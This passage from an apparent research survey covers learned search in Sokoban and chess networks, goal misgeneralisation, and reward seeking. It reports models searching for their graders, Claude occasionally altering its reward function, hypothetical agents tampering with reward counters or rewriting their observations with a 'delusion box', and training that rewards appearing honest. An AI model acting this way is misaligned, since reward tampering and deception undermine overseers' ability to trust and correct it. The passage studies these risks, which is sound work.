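For each square, their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. Each probe had just 160 weights and used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. The probes far outperformed others that were given only the board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a gap or another flaw.

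The arrows changed while the agent computed. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In some levels the agent first represented an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. These examples are weaker evidence of evaluation than a measurement would be, because the researchers selected and interpreted them. Bush and colleagues did measure an improvement in the plans over time. When they made the agent wait for five steps, the arrows matched its later behaviour increasingly well. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could read its plans well.

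The researchers tested the interventions on 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. Half the levels offered two routes for the agent to walk, and the other half offered two routes for pushing a box. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers edited its activations to represent "never" along the short route and the first step of the long one. With edits to the third layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for edits of the same size made with random probes. It pushed a box the long way in 80.6% of trials, compared with 4.1% for random probes. The box edits worked less well in the first layer, where the rates were 56.2% and 31.5%.

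At about the same time, Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on much harder levels and could predict pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its reward. The circles mostly begin in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is still poor, and the plan improves about 60% faster per step during a circle than at comparable moments. Making the agent wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. When they retrained it with an option to stand still at a lower penalty, standing still replaced many of the circles.

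The agent therefore walks around largely to gain computing time. In this version of the game each step lowers the score by 0.1, so six steps lower it by 0.6. The agent makes up this loss if the extra steps raise its chance of the 10-point bonus by 6 percentage points, even before counting the penalties that accumulate in an unsolvable level.

Despite this, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search as they define it. They could not find a value attached to each plan, or several complete plans held at once. The waiting time a level needed also did not correspond to the work that A*, a standard search algorithm, does on it. The evidence fitted a network that holds one plan and keeps repairing it.

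### Path channels

A second team from the same laboratory then read the algorithm from the network's weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that many single channels represent the plan, so researchers can see it without a probe. In a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Short-term channels cover about the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover roughly steps 10 to 50. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times, because a long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over.

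Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are path channels, which hold the planned routes of boxes, the agent, or both. The other 37 represent the next action, the positions of objects, or nothing that the researchers could identify. To test this division, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6% when done to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when done to the other 37. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this gap, since erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

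The network builds a route from both ends. In a row of five squares labelled A to E, with a box on A and the target on E, the agent has to push the box right from A, B, C and D. The finished plan is therefore a high number on each of those four squares in a "box right" channel. First, weights that respond to the box raise the number on A, and weights that respond to the target raise the number on D. Plan extension kernels, which are blocks of weights that pass activity from a square to its neighbours, then extend the route forwards from A to B and backwards from D to C, where the two segments meet. Other kernels pass activity between channels for different directions, so that routes can turn corners. These are weaker, so the network tends to continue straight until something is in the way.

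If there is a wall on C, the network puts a negative number there. The kernels that extend routes also spread this number back to B and A, which prunes the segment and lets a different route grow from A. To check that walls cause the pruning, the researchers changed the negative numbers at a wall to positive ones, and the network's plan then went through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same kind of edit prevented pruning in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones.

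Two good routes may also leave the same square in different directions. The short-term channels for those directions inhibit each other there, so the stronger one soon suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. They built a level in which a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but only one remained after about two steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the channels for the two directions, both routes stayed active. This comes close to the direct evidence that the 2024 study lacked.

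The kernels also contain part of a world model that nobody designed. They encode which square a box reaches after a push in each direction, and the negative numbers rule out pushes into walls.

Finally, the researchers changed activations to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action over the whole board | 99.7% |
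| Channels that mark the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Probe for box movement, from the 2024 study | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for agent movement, from the 2024 study | 20.7% |

Reading the channels directly thus helps a lot with the agent's own movement but only slightly with the boxes. Agent-movement channels score lower partly because they affect behaviour only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was pushing one. The channels in the top two rows have the highest success rates even though they hold only the next action, so a high success rate doesn't show that a channel holds a plan.

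The account has also supported successful predictions. On boards much larger than those in training, the original network fails because activity fades along long routes. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve one 40-by-40 level. Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, had developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. But the researchers can't yet explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why slightly moving an obstacle or the agent sometimes makes its plan worse.

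### The claim to have found a mesa-optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. They call it agentic because it acts in an environment, unlike the transformers that fit a regression. They interpret the activity in the path channels as both a plan and a learned value function. Targets supply positive activity and obstacles negative, and the winner-takes-all mechanism selects the stronger route.

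If that is the network's objective, it differs from the reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a long route should score lower than a short one, but a route's activity does not fall with its length. The researchers showed this by placing two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each ending two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, which incurs about 0.6 points more in penalties. When the long route ended three squares short and the short one two, the network chose the short one.

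The agent usually prefers short routes because they connect first. Each round of computation extends a route by only a few squares, and the first route to connect tends to suppress its rivals. A separate output estimates future reward, probably by counting the squares in the plan, but the network doesn't use this information about length to choose between routes. Training penalized longer routes, and the network learned to favor the first route to connect rather than the shortest. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this difference harmless, and in ordinary levels it almost always is.

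Whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends partly on how strictly one reads "search". The network solves a broad range of levels by extending, pruning and selecting among partial routes. Wentworth would count this as search, and it resembles "efficient iteration" in Demski's range of strategies, where a courier works outwards from the customer. A stricter reading would require the network to list complete plans and score each one, which it does not do. The older negative finding and the newer positive one are compatible, because the earlier team looked for separate plans with separate values, while the later team found competing route segments whose strength represents both the plan and its value.

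The other term, "explicitly represented", applies to the objective. A network passes the workable test from the previous section if it has a part that rates options and changing only that part changes which option wins. In the DRC network, the same number represents both the move "push right here" and how strongly the network favours that route, so editing it changes the plan and its rating together. A better test would be to move only the signal that marks a target, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the network builds routes to the new place. None of the interventions described above does this.

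So the network contains a learned search in a fairly ordinary sense, and it is reasonable to call it a mesa-optimiser if the term is read generously. The stricter claim, that it ranks outcomes by an objective that could be extracted and replaced, still lacks support. It is also unclear what the network treats as a target, because a level's targets always had the same colour in training, just as the courier's customers always had blue doors.

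### Looking ahead in chess

Sokoban networks are small, with about 1.3 million weights. The first detailed evidence of look-ahead in a much stronger player came from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the engine's hand-written search and studied only the transformer that suggests moves, which has 109 million weights. The transformer processes each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model processes each word, so researchers can look for information about a move at the squares it involves.

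The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. To find out which squares mattered, they replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. The third move is the player's second, since moves by both sides count. Replacing the middle-layer activations on the square where that move would end made the correct first move less likely, an effect equivalent to its probability falling from 50% to 13%. Almost all other squares mattered far less. One attention head, a component that carries information between squares, often passed information from the third move's square back to the first move's. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

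The study showed that the network uses information about later moves, at least in difficult tactical positions, but did not test whether it compares lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the method to the fifth and seventh moves and found a weak signal for the seventh, near the limit of what the network can do. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative solution. Disrupting the squares that belonged to one line often made the network switch to the other, as expected if it considers both. But a network that only responded to two familiar patterns on the board could switch in the same way, so this is weaker evidence of search than the Sokoban result, where researchers located the connections through which routes compete.

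Working look-ahead does not guarantee that a network will choose the best move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations after each layer of the same network into a choice of move. In thousands of puzzles, some intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions. The network's estimate of who will win favoured the position after the correct move in 97% of them, and almost half led to a forced checkmate.

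The final layers had replaced sharp moves with safe ones. Of these puzzles, 87% involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from safety-related features, the network played the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously missed. Look-ahead inside a network therefore does not necessarily control what the network does. An observer who identified the goal of the look-ahead and assumed that the network's behaviour served the same goal would predict the wrong move in all of these positions.

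### Rhymes and graphs

In a language model, the counterpart of a future move is a later word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its activations represented candidates for that line's last word, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of one candidate, the model ended the line with a different word. When they inserted the representation of another word, the model wrote a line that led up to it.

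This is good evidence that the model plans an end point, and having more than one candidate is a step towards search, but it doesn't show that the model drafts several lines internally and compares them. Taufeeque and colleagues add that this type of explanation holds only for the prompt studied, whereas one based on weights, like theirs for Sokoban, applies to every input.

Theoretical work can establish how much search a transformer is able to do. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) analyses depth-first search on a network of one-way links. Using this method, the courier would at each junction take a street that leads somewhere new. If there were none, the courier would return to the previous junction and try another street from there. The transformer receives the list of links as its prompt and writes down each junction as it goes, so its output is also its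 record of where it has been.

They prove that a single layer is badly suited to this, because in a densely connected network with $N$ junctions, the information the layer must handle at one position grows in proportion to $N^2$. With two layers, an amount proportional to $N \log N$ per layer is enough. For 1,000 junctions, these amounts are about a million and about ten thousand, up to constant factors.

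More layers allow the transformer to look ahead before it writes the next junction. With $k$ layers, where $k$ is at least 3, it can take into account what is reachable within

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps. The horizon grows this fast because each layer can combine what the previous one computed. If a layer has worked out what lies within 4 streets of every junction, the next can join these results to cover 8. Three layers give a horizon of 2, five give 5, eight give 33 and ten give 129. Eight layers are therefore enough for a customer 20 streets away, instead of the 20 that a street-by-street search would need.

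The formula describes what a transformer could do with suitable weights. Ma and Sojoudi's proof that training finds such weights covers only the two-layer transformer, and it assumes carefully arranged examples and an idealised form of gradient descent. That transformer picks an unvisited neighbour and looks no further ahead, so the search it provably learns happens in the steps it writes out. The theorem doesn't establish whether training also produces the deeper look-ahead. Ma and Sojoudi also don't claim that the look-ahead, where it exists, shortens the search in the worst case.

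### Where a language-model agent searches

A current language-model agent writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with one pass through the network for each token. It can write out reasoning before it answers and use tools, for instance to run a program and read the output. Search can take place inside a single pass, in the written reasoning, or in the environment.

An agent repairing a faulty program could choose among three possible repairs in several ways. Its activations might represent all three and suppress two before it writes anything. It might instead describe all three in text, predict what each would do and choose one. Or it might apply each repair in turn, run the tests and keep the one that passes. The final program could be the same in every case, but a log of the agent's text and tool calls would show only the written comparison and the trials.

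Search over a model and search over the world can go wrong in different ways. An agent that compares repairs internally or in writing is searching over a model, which leaves it open to the optimiser's curse. An agent that tries the repairs out is searching over the world, and a bad trial may delete somebody's files. The same algorithm can do either kind of search. For example, a transformer can explore a description of a town by writing "412, 413, back to 412", and a courier can explore the town itself by driving the same sequence.

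Ma and Sojoudi's analysis distinguishes search within a pass from search through written steps. In their setting, the number of layers limits how far the network looks ahead within a pass, while backtracking and the record of visited places depend on the written steps. This suggests testing real agents by varying one resource and holding the others fixed. An agent that still solves a problem when it has to answer immediately must have done the work within its passes or remembered the answer. If it needs written reasoning but no tools, its success does not come from real trials.

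The circling Sokoban agent shows why such tests need care, because its walking gave it time to compute but could be mistaken for exploration. The whole board was visible from the start, so walking revealed nothing new, and the agent circled much less when it was forced to wait. A language-model agent that makes several tool calls before it succeeds might also be gaining time to compute. Experimenters could test this by replacing the results of those calls with uninformative text of the same length. If the agent does just as well, the calls helped by giving it time to compute rather than new information.

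Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, which corrects itself in the middle of its written reasoning. Text that appears to reject an alternative is evidence of search only if it affects the answer. Researchers can check this by deleting or changing the rejected option and letting the model continue. The forgotten chess puzzles are a reason to check, because there the network carried out a sound computation that its output did not reflect.

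### What does not carry over from small networks

The Sokoban and chess results show that ordinary training can produce networks that represent future moves and, at least in Sokoban, make alternatives compete. The details generalize much less. In DRC, every square of the board has its own place in the memory, which is why researchers could read a route from one channel. A language model has no such grid for most of its tasks, so the absence of readable path channels would be weak evidence that it doesn't plan. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other kinds of networks may learn a different algorithm for the same game.

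The game studies also relied on knowing the right answer. Jenner and colleagues could look for the third move because each puzzle came with its best line of play. They draw no immediate conclusions about language models. When an agent drafts a contract or repairs a program, there may be many good continuations, and a researcher won't know in advance which future step to look for.

DRC applies no step penalty when it chooses between routes. This is also specific to DRC, because it results from the way its routes grow a few squares at a time and suppress one another when they connect. It gives no reason to expect language-model agents to ignore penalties, but it does show that an agent can behave almost as its reward prescribes while using a different criterion internally.

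DRC can store what it works out about a level only in its activations, while a language-model agent can also write intermediate results as text, or run the program and see what happens. Training on the outcome alone rewards all of these methods equally if they lead to the same success, so it may produce less search within a single pass through the network than a small network needs for a box puzzle. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. An agent that can write notes and use tools could learn to do so even if no single pass compares two plans.

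## How training leaves the goal open

The Sokoban network favours the first route to connect over the shortest one, and training did not correct this because the two are almost always the same. An agent's goal can differ from the intended one for the same reason. Training scores only behaviour, so an episode discourages a goal only if pursuing that goal leads to different behaviour and a lower reward in that episode.

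### One episode in a hundred

Suppose the designers change the simulator so that in 1% of episodes the customer waits behind a green door and the blue door is somewhere else. A courier that always goes to the blue door loses at most the reward from those episodes, or about 1% of its total. Learning to look for the customer instead would therefore gain it no more than saving one move on every delivery, which raises the total by about 1% when $\gamma = 0.99$.

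The simplest update rule ignores episodes without reward, so the pressure is weaker still. The courier learns nothing from taking a parcel to the wrong house, and it learns from a rare episode only if it happens to reach the customer. More elaborate methods compare each return with an expected one, so failures do count. But if the customer is always behind the blue door, the goals of reaching the customer and reaching the blue door earn the same reward in every episode, and no method that uses only reward can distinguish them.

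*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proved a general version of this. The proof assumes training ends with some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations in which the true goal and a proxy goal conflict. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy can meet that standard and still pursue the proxy perfectly after training.

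The loss can then be large. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 1%, and the courier moves to a town where the goals conflict in 90% of episodes. If each conflict can reduce the return by more than 0.8 out of a possible 1, the courier's average return may be more than 0.72 below the best possible. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar result for many training strategies. Both results show that training may produce such a policy, but not how often it will.

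### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported the first experiments on the subject in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. A character starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to a coin, which gives the only reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, it was in a random reachable place, and the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

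An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway, so the failure rate is easy to misread. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often. More variation was needed in mazes. An agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

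In another environment, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

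The percentage of unusual episodes that training needs varies between environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that, in three maze games of their own, standard training needed levels that distinguish the goals to make up about 10% of the total in two games and about 1% in the third.

They also tested a remedy based on regret, the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return in the same situation. A courier that goes to the blue door has no regret in an ordinary episode but high regret when the customer is elsewhere. An algorithm that looks for high-regret episodes and repeats them will therefore repeat those that distinguish the two goals. In theory, a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in any mixture of the situations covered.

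Every version of the method learned to find the cheese when only 1% of levels placed it away from its usual corner. But in the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because it estimated the best possible return badly. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual episodes, and a way to generate them if the training levels contain none.

### Lost skill, flawed reward and wrong goal

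Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. During training, a bot that knew the order often visited the spheres too, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, the agent lost competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the bot with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past all the obstacles and scored far worse than a random policy. It kept following even though it could observe its own negative rewards. This was goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

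Exploiting a flawed reward is a different fault. A courier that collects signatures because the software rewards them will score well by that reward in any town, whereas a courier that goes to the blue door scores badly by its training reward once the customer lives elsewhere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur in one system.

Human raters supply much of the feedback for language models, so it can be hard to tell whether the feedback was wrong or the model learned the wrong goal from correct feedback. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. If training contained few harmful questions, the goal "give an informative answer" would have fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they may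 have rewarded answers like this one. Shah and colleagues do not decide between the two explanations.

Whether an agent's fault lies in its world model or its goal affects how to fix it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with a learned model. Predicting the results of its actions more accurately should make the agent more competent, but if it scores outcomes wrongly, it will also pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

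### Which goal training selects

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that bring more frequent feedback. What counts as simple for a network is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite tendency in its agents.

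Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as red crosses or black rings in small mazes. Some agents trained on one goal object and others on two in succession, with 3 million training steps for each. The researchers then put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses attracted agents most strongly.

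Agents also continued to favour features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the second goal lacked those features. An agent that learned to reach red crosses and then black crosses came to prefer crosses more strongly, but it learned much less about black than it would have if the shape had been new. Reversing the order of two goals with a shared feature could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

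A simplified calculation shows how an old goal can hold back a new one. Suppose the courier's probability of going to the right house is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_c+w_d)}}$$

where $w_c$ and $w_d$ are the weights it gives to the customer's entry and the blue door's entry on its list. A small increase in either weight raises $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times that increase. When both weights are 0, $p$ is 50% and this factor is 0.25. Once $w_d$ has reached 4, $p$ is 98% and the factor is about 0.018. The customer's weight then grows about 14 times more slowly, because the courier already succeeds nearly every time without it.

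Brown and Young predict their agents' preferences in a similar way. They simulate how a few latent variables would change during training and use the result to predict which object an agent will choose. The predictions were accurate, including for kinds of training sequence not used to fit the method. This is encouraging, though the mazes were 8 by 8 squares and the researchers knew which features might matter.

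### What the training text contributes

Examples can leave a goal open even without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $x+y-3$. Every expression in the samples had two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. Given $6+2$, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The samples fitted the goals "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question" equally well.

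Developers usually train language models on large amounts of text before they train them to behave in particular ways. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied how much of this text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. Models behaved worse when the text included more documents about misaligned AI, and adding documents about aligned AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

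Training on documents can also determine which goal a model learns when later examples fit more than one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about their own specifications, the written accounts of how each should behave. One specification explained a set of cheese preferences as a concern for affordability, and the other explained the same preferences as a liking for American things. Both models then received the same training on conversations that expressed those preferences. Although the conversations fit both values, each model applied the value from its own specification to other subjects.

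The effects of training a model on one value are hard to predict from the value's written description. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on single values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models, then measured changes in the models' adherence to other values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted how training on one would affect the other (rank correlation 0.05). Similarity between the model's activations when it applied the values was a better predictor (0.45). A symmetric measure of similarity could have reached at most about 0.89, so most of the pattern remains unexplained.

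### What does reward produce?

Researchers disagree about which kind of goal this process will tend to produce in more capable agents. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, sets out the main candidates for a hypothetical future system and describes himself and his co-forecasters as extremely uncertain. Four couriers show how the candidates differ:

| What training produced | The customer is behind a green door and the blue door is elsewhere | The counter that records rewards is unlocked |
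|---|---|---|
| A reward seeker | Goes to the green door, which brings the reward | Changes the counter |
| An agent with the intended goal | Goes to the green door | Delivers the parcel |
| An agent with a proxy goal | Goes to the blue door | Takes the parcel to the blue door |
| An agent with context-dependent drives | Depends on which drives the scene activates | Depends on whether anything similar brought reward in training |

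The case for expecting a reward seeker is that an agent with any other goal will sometimes pass up reward, and training will then change it. There is some evidence that models pay attention to how they are evaluated. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that models related to OpenAI's o3 sometimes searched their environment for traces of the program that would grade them, and that they reasoned about the evaluation more often as their reinforcement learning progressed.

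The strongest objection is still Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward reshapes a network without giving it an aim. For example, a courier that never touches the counter is never reinforced for touching it. *Two notions of a goal*, a forum post, distinguishes the success metric used to adjust an agent during learning from the target states the agent acts to bring about. If learning stops before deployment, only the target states still guide the agent's actions.

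Turner has since become more open to the possibility that training reinforces thoughts about reward from the start, because language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a reward seeker spontaneously, and he cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Written reasoning about graders doesn't prove that a model is a reward seeker, since the model might want a high score for the sake of something else.

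One reason for optimism is that language models already have concepts for what their developers want, so training may only have to connect those concepts to action. But a model can understand an intention without adopting it, and raters make mistakes. Kokotajlo points out that training may reward a model more for appearing honest than for being honest. Such cases are worse than leaving the goal open, because training pushes the model away from the intended goal.

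The game experiments support the expectation that trained agents will learn proxy goals. But the intended goal also brings high reward in training, so an agent needs some further reason to learn a proxy instead. In CoinRun, running right was probably easier to learn than recognising a coin. For a language model, its developers' actual request may be easier to represent than some odd substitute. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples give little information about how common it is.

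In shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, training doesn't have to produce a single goal. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that activates in situations like those where it earlier led to reward. The courier might have one shard that steers towards blue paint and another that steers towards a waiting figure, each stronger in some streets than in others. Kokotajlo describes a similar possibility as an "if-else compromise", in which an agent pursues different goals in different conditions. In his "weighted compromise", the agent always balances the same goals against one another.

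Shard theory can explain almost any behaviour afterwards by naming a shard that was active, so it is testable only if researchers state in advance which shards an agent has and what activates them. Brown and Young's method does something close to this for mazes. It derives the strength of each influence from the training history, then compares its predictions with the agent's choices. Nobody has done the same for a large language model.

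### Does vague training produce a vague goal?

Some specifications are too vague to determine a single goal, even if training follows them perfectly. Kokotajlo asks whether "always be honest" forbids white lies or true but misleading statements. He adds that even a thousand-page specification would leave grey areas, as legal codes do. One conclusion is that an agent trained on such a specification has no single goal to discover.

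CoinRun provides some support for this view. The agents had a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses moves. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and its highest values when the character stood at the final wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs that reached the wall, the actor went through it and kept moving right. The same training run had taught the critic to favour the wall and the actor to favour moving right, and neither had learned to favour the coin.

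But even when training leaves the goal open, the trained network's weights are definite numbers. They give a probability for every action in every situation, including the courier's first delivery to a green door. The random starting weights can affect which goal emerges, but Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they repeated their training with different ones.

Brown and Young tested whether such choices fit together. They gave each object a single score for each agent and assumed that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent prefers one object to the other. If A scores 1 point more than B, and B scores 1 point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C also 73%, and A over C 88%. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the other pairs. Training had not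 required this consistency, because the agents had only one goal object at a time during training.

This is good evidence against the idea that behaviour becomes arbitrary wherever training left the goal open. It doesn't show that each agent had one goal, since several drives of fixed strength would also produce consistent scores. Drives that vary with the surroundings are harder to rule out, because Brown and Young averaged each preference over 100 mazes. An agent that favoured crosses in some layouts and rings in others could have had a stable average score for each.

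## Goals expressed in the agent's own model

Brown and Young's agents chose fairly consistently between objects they had never encountered together in training. An agent would also do this if it planned with a world model and rated the predicted results by some variable in that model. The variable can form without anyone defining it, as the agent learns to predict its surroundings, and it becomes a goal once the agent learns from reward to value it.

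### How a variable becomes a goal

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that the agent infers from its observations rather than observes directly. Suppose a courier agent learns to predict what it will see at each house and whether it can hand over a parcel there. A hand-over works only at the customer's house, which in training is always the one with the blue door. A compressed model can therefore use one variable $z$, which is 1 at that house and 0 everywhere else, to predict both whether the door is blue and whether a hand-over will work. The model contains only this number, which engineers might label "blue door" or "customer".

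Reward then gives the variable a value. Suppose the courier expects a reward of $wz$ from each attempt to hand over a parcel, and adjusts $w$ when it gets the actual reward $r$:

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(r - wz)\,z$$

If $w$ starts at 0, it is 0.1 after one delivery, about 0.65 after 10 and 0.99 after 44. Failed attempts at other houses change nothing, because $z$ is 0 there.

Finally, the courier plans by running possible routes through its map and scoring each one by the value of $wz$ where the route ends, discounted for the number of moves. Once $w$ is close to 1, a route to the junction where $z$ is 1 scores well, while a route to any other house scores 0. The courier can therefore pursue $z$ along streets it has never driven, as long as they are on its map.

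This goal is only as exact as $z$. Suppose that outside training $z$ is 0.6 for a blue door with nobody waiting and 0.4 for a customer at a green door. No reward depended on these values, but the planner will still use them, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ it will drive up to 40 extra moves to reach the blue door instead of the customer.

The researcher Steven Byrnes has a similar picture of the brain. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes it, a learning subsystem models the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work, while a steering subsystem teaches it what to aim for.

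### Goals about observations and goals about the world

The variable $z$ describes the town, but designers could also define a goal by what the agent observes, such as "the camera shows the customer holding the parcel". In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) examined what very capable agents would do with such goals. They imagined a delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. With each action, the agent supplies a function $d$ and then receives $d(o)$ instead of the true observation $o$.

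They considered four idealised agents. A reinforcement-learning agent gets its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it would earn honestly. Using the box is worth at least $p$, and not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent will therefore use the box once

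$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For an agent that earns 0.8 honestly, the threshold is about 83%. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can explore until it is as sure as it needs to be.

An agent with a goal defined on its observations needs far less certainty to use the box. In this set-up, the value of reaching the goal halves with every step of delay. If a real delivery takes 20 moves and the box can show the right picture after one move, the agent will use the box when $p$ is above $2^{-19}$, or about 1 in 500,000. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly will also use the box, because the box can make those observations predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to avoid the box, since it can't learn anything new about the world from a program it wrote itself.

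Ring and Orseau offer arguments for these results rather than full proofs. The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box only because it is defined to maximise observed reward. As Turner argued, a trained agent need not maximise observed reward.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed to avoid the problem by defining utility, the quantity the agent maximises, on a learned model. The agent infers a model $q$ from its history $h$ of actions and observations, then averages the utility over the hidden states $x$ that the model considers possible:

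$$u(h) = \sum_x P(x \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, x)$$

In his first example, the world has three on-off variables, and the agent sees two of them. It scores 1 at each step if its action matches the third, which always equals the previous value of one of the visible variables. An agent that keeps watching therefore always knows the answer. The agent can also overwrite what it sees, but then it has to rely on the variables' usual pattern, which breaks 1% of the time. One blind step lowers its chance of being right from 100% to 99%, and after 100 blind steps the chance is about 66%. The agent chooses not to overwrite what it sees because doing so would make its estimates worse.

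Similarly, a courier with the goal "the parcel is with the customer" gains nothing by holding a photograph of a happy customer in front of its camera, because its model predicts that the parcel will still be in the van. However, Hibbard gives two examples rather than a proof about a broad class of agents. He also notes that if the world were fully predictable, an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to keep observing it.

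Achieving a goal defined on a model depends on the model being right. Hibbard's web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. A search will also tend to find and exploit any errors in the model that make a plan look good.

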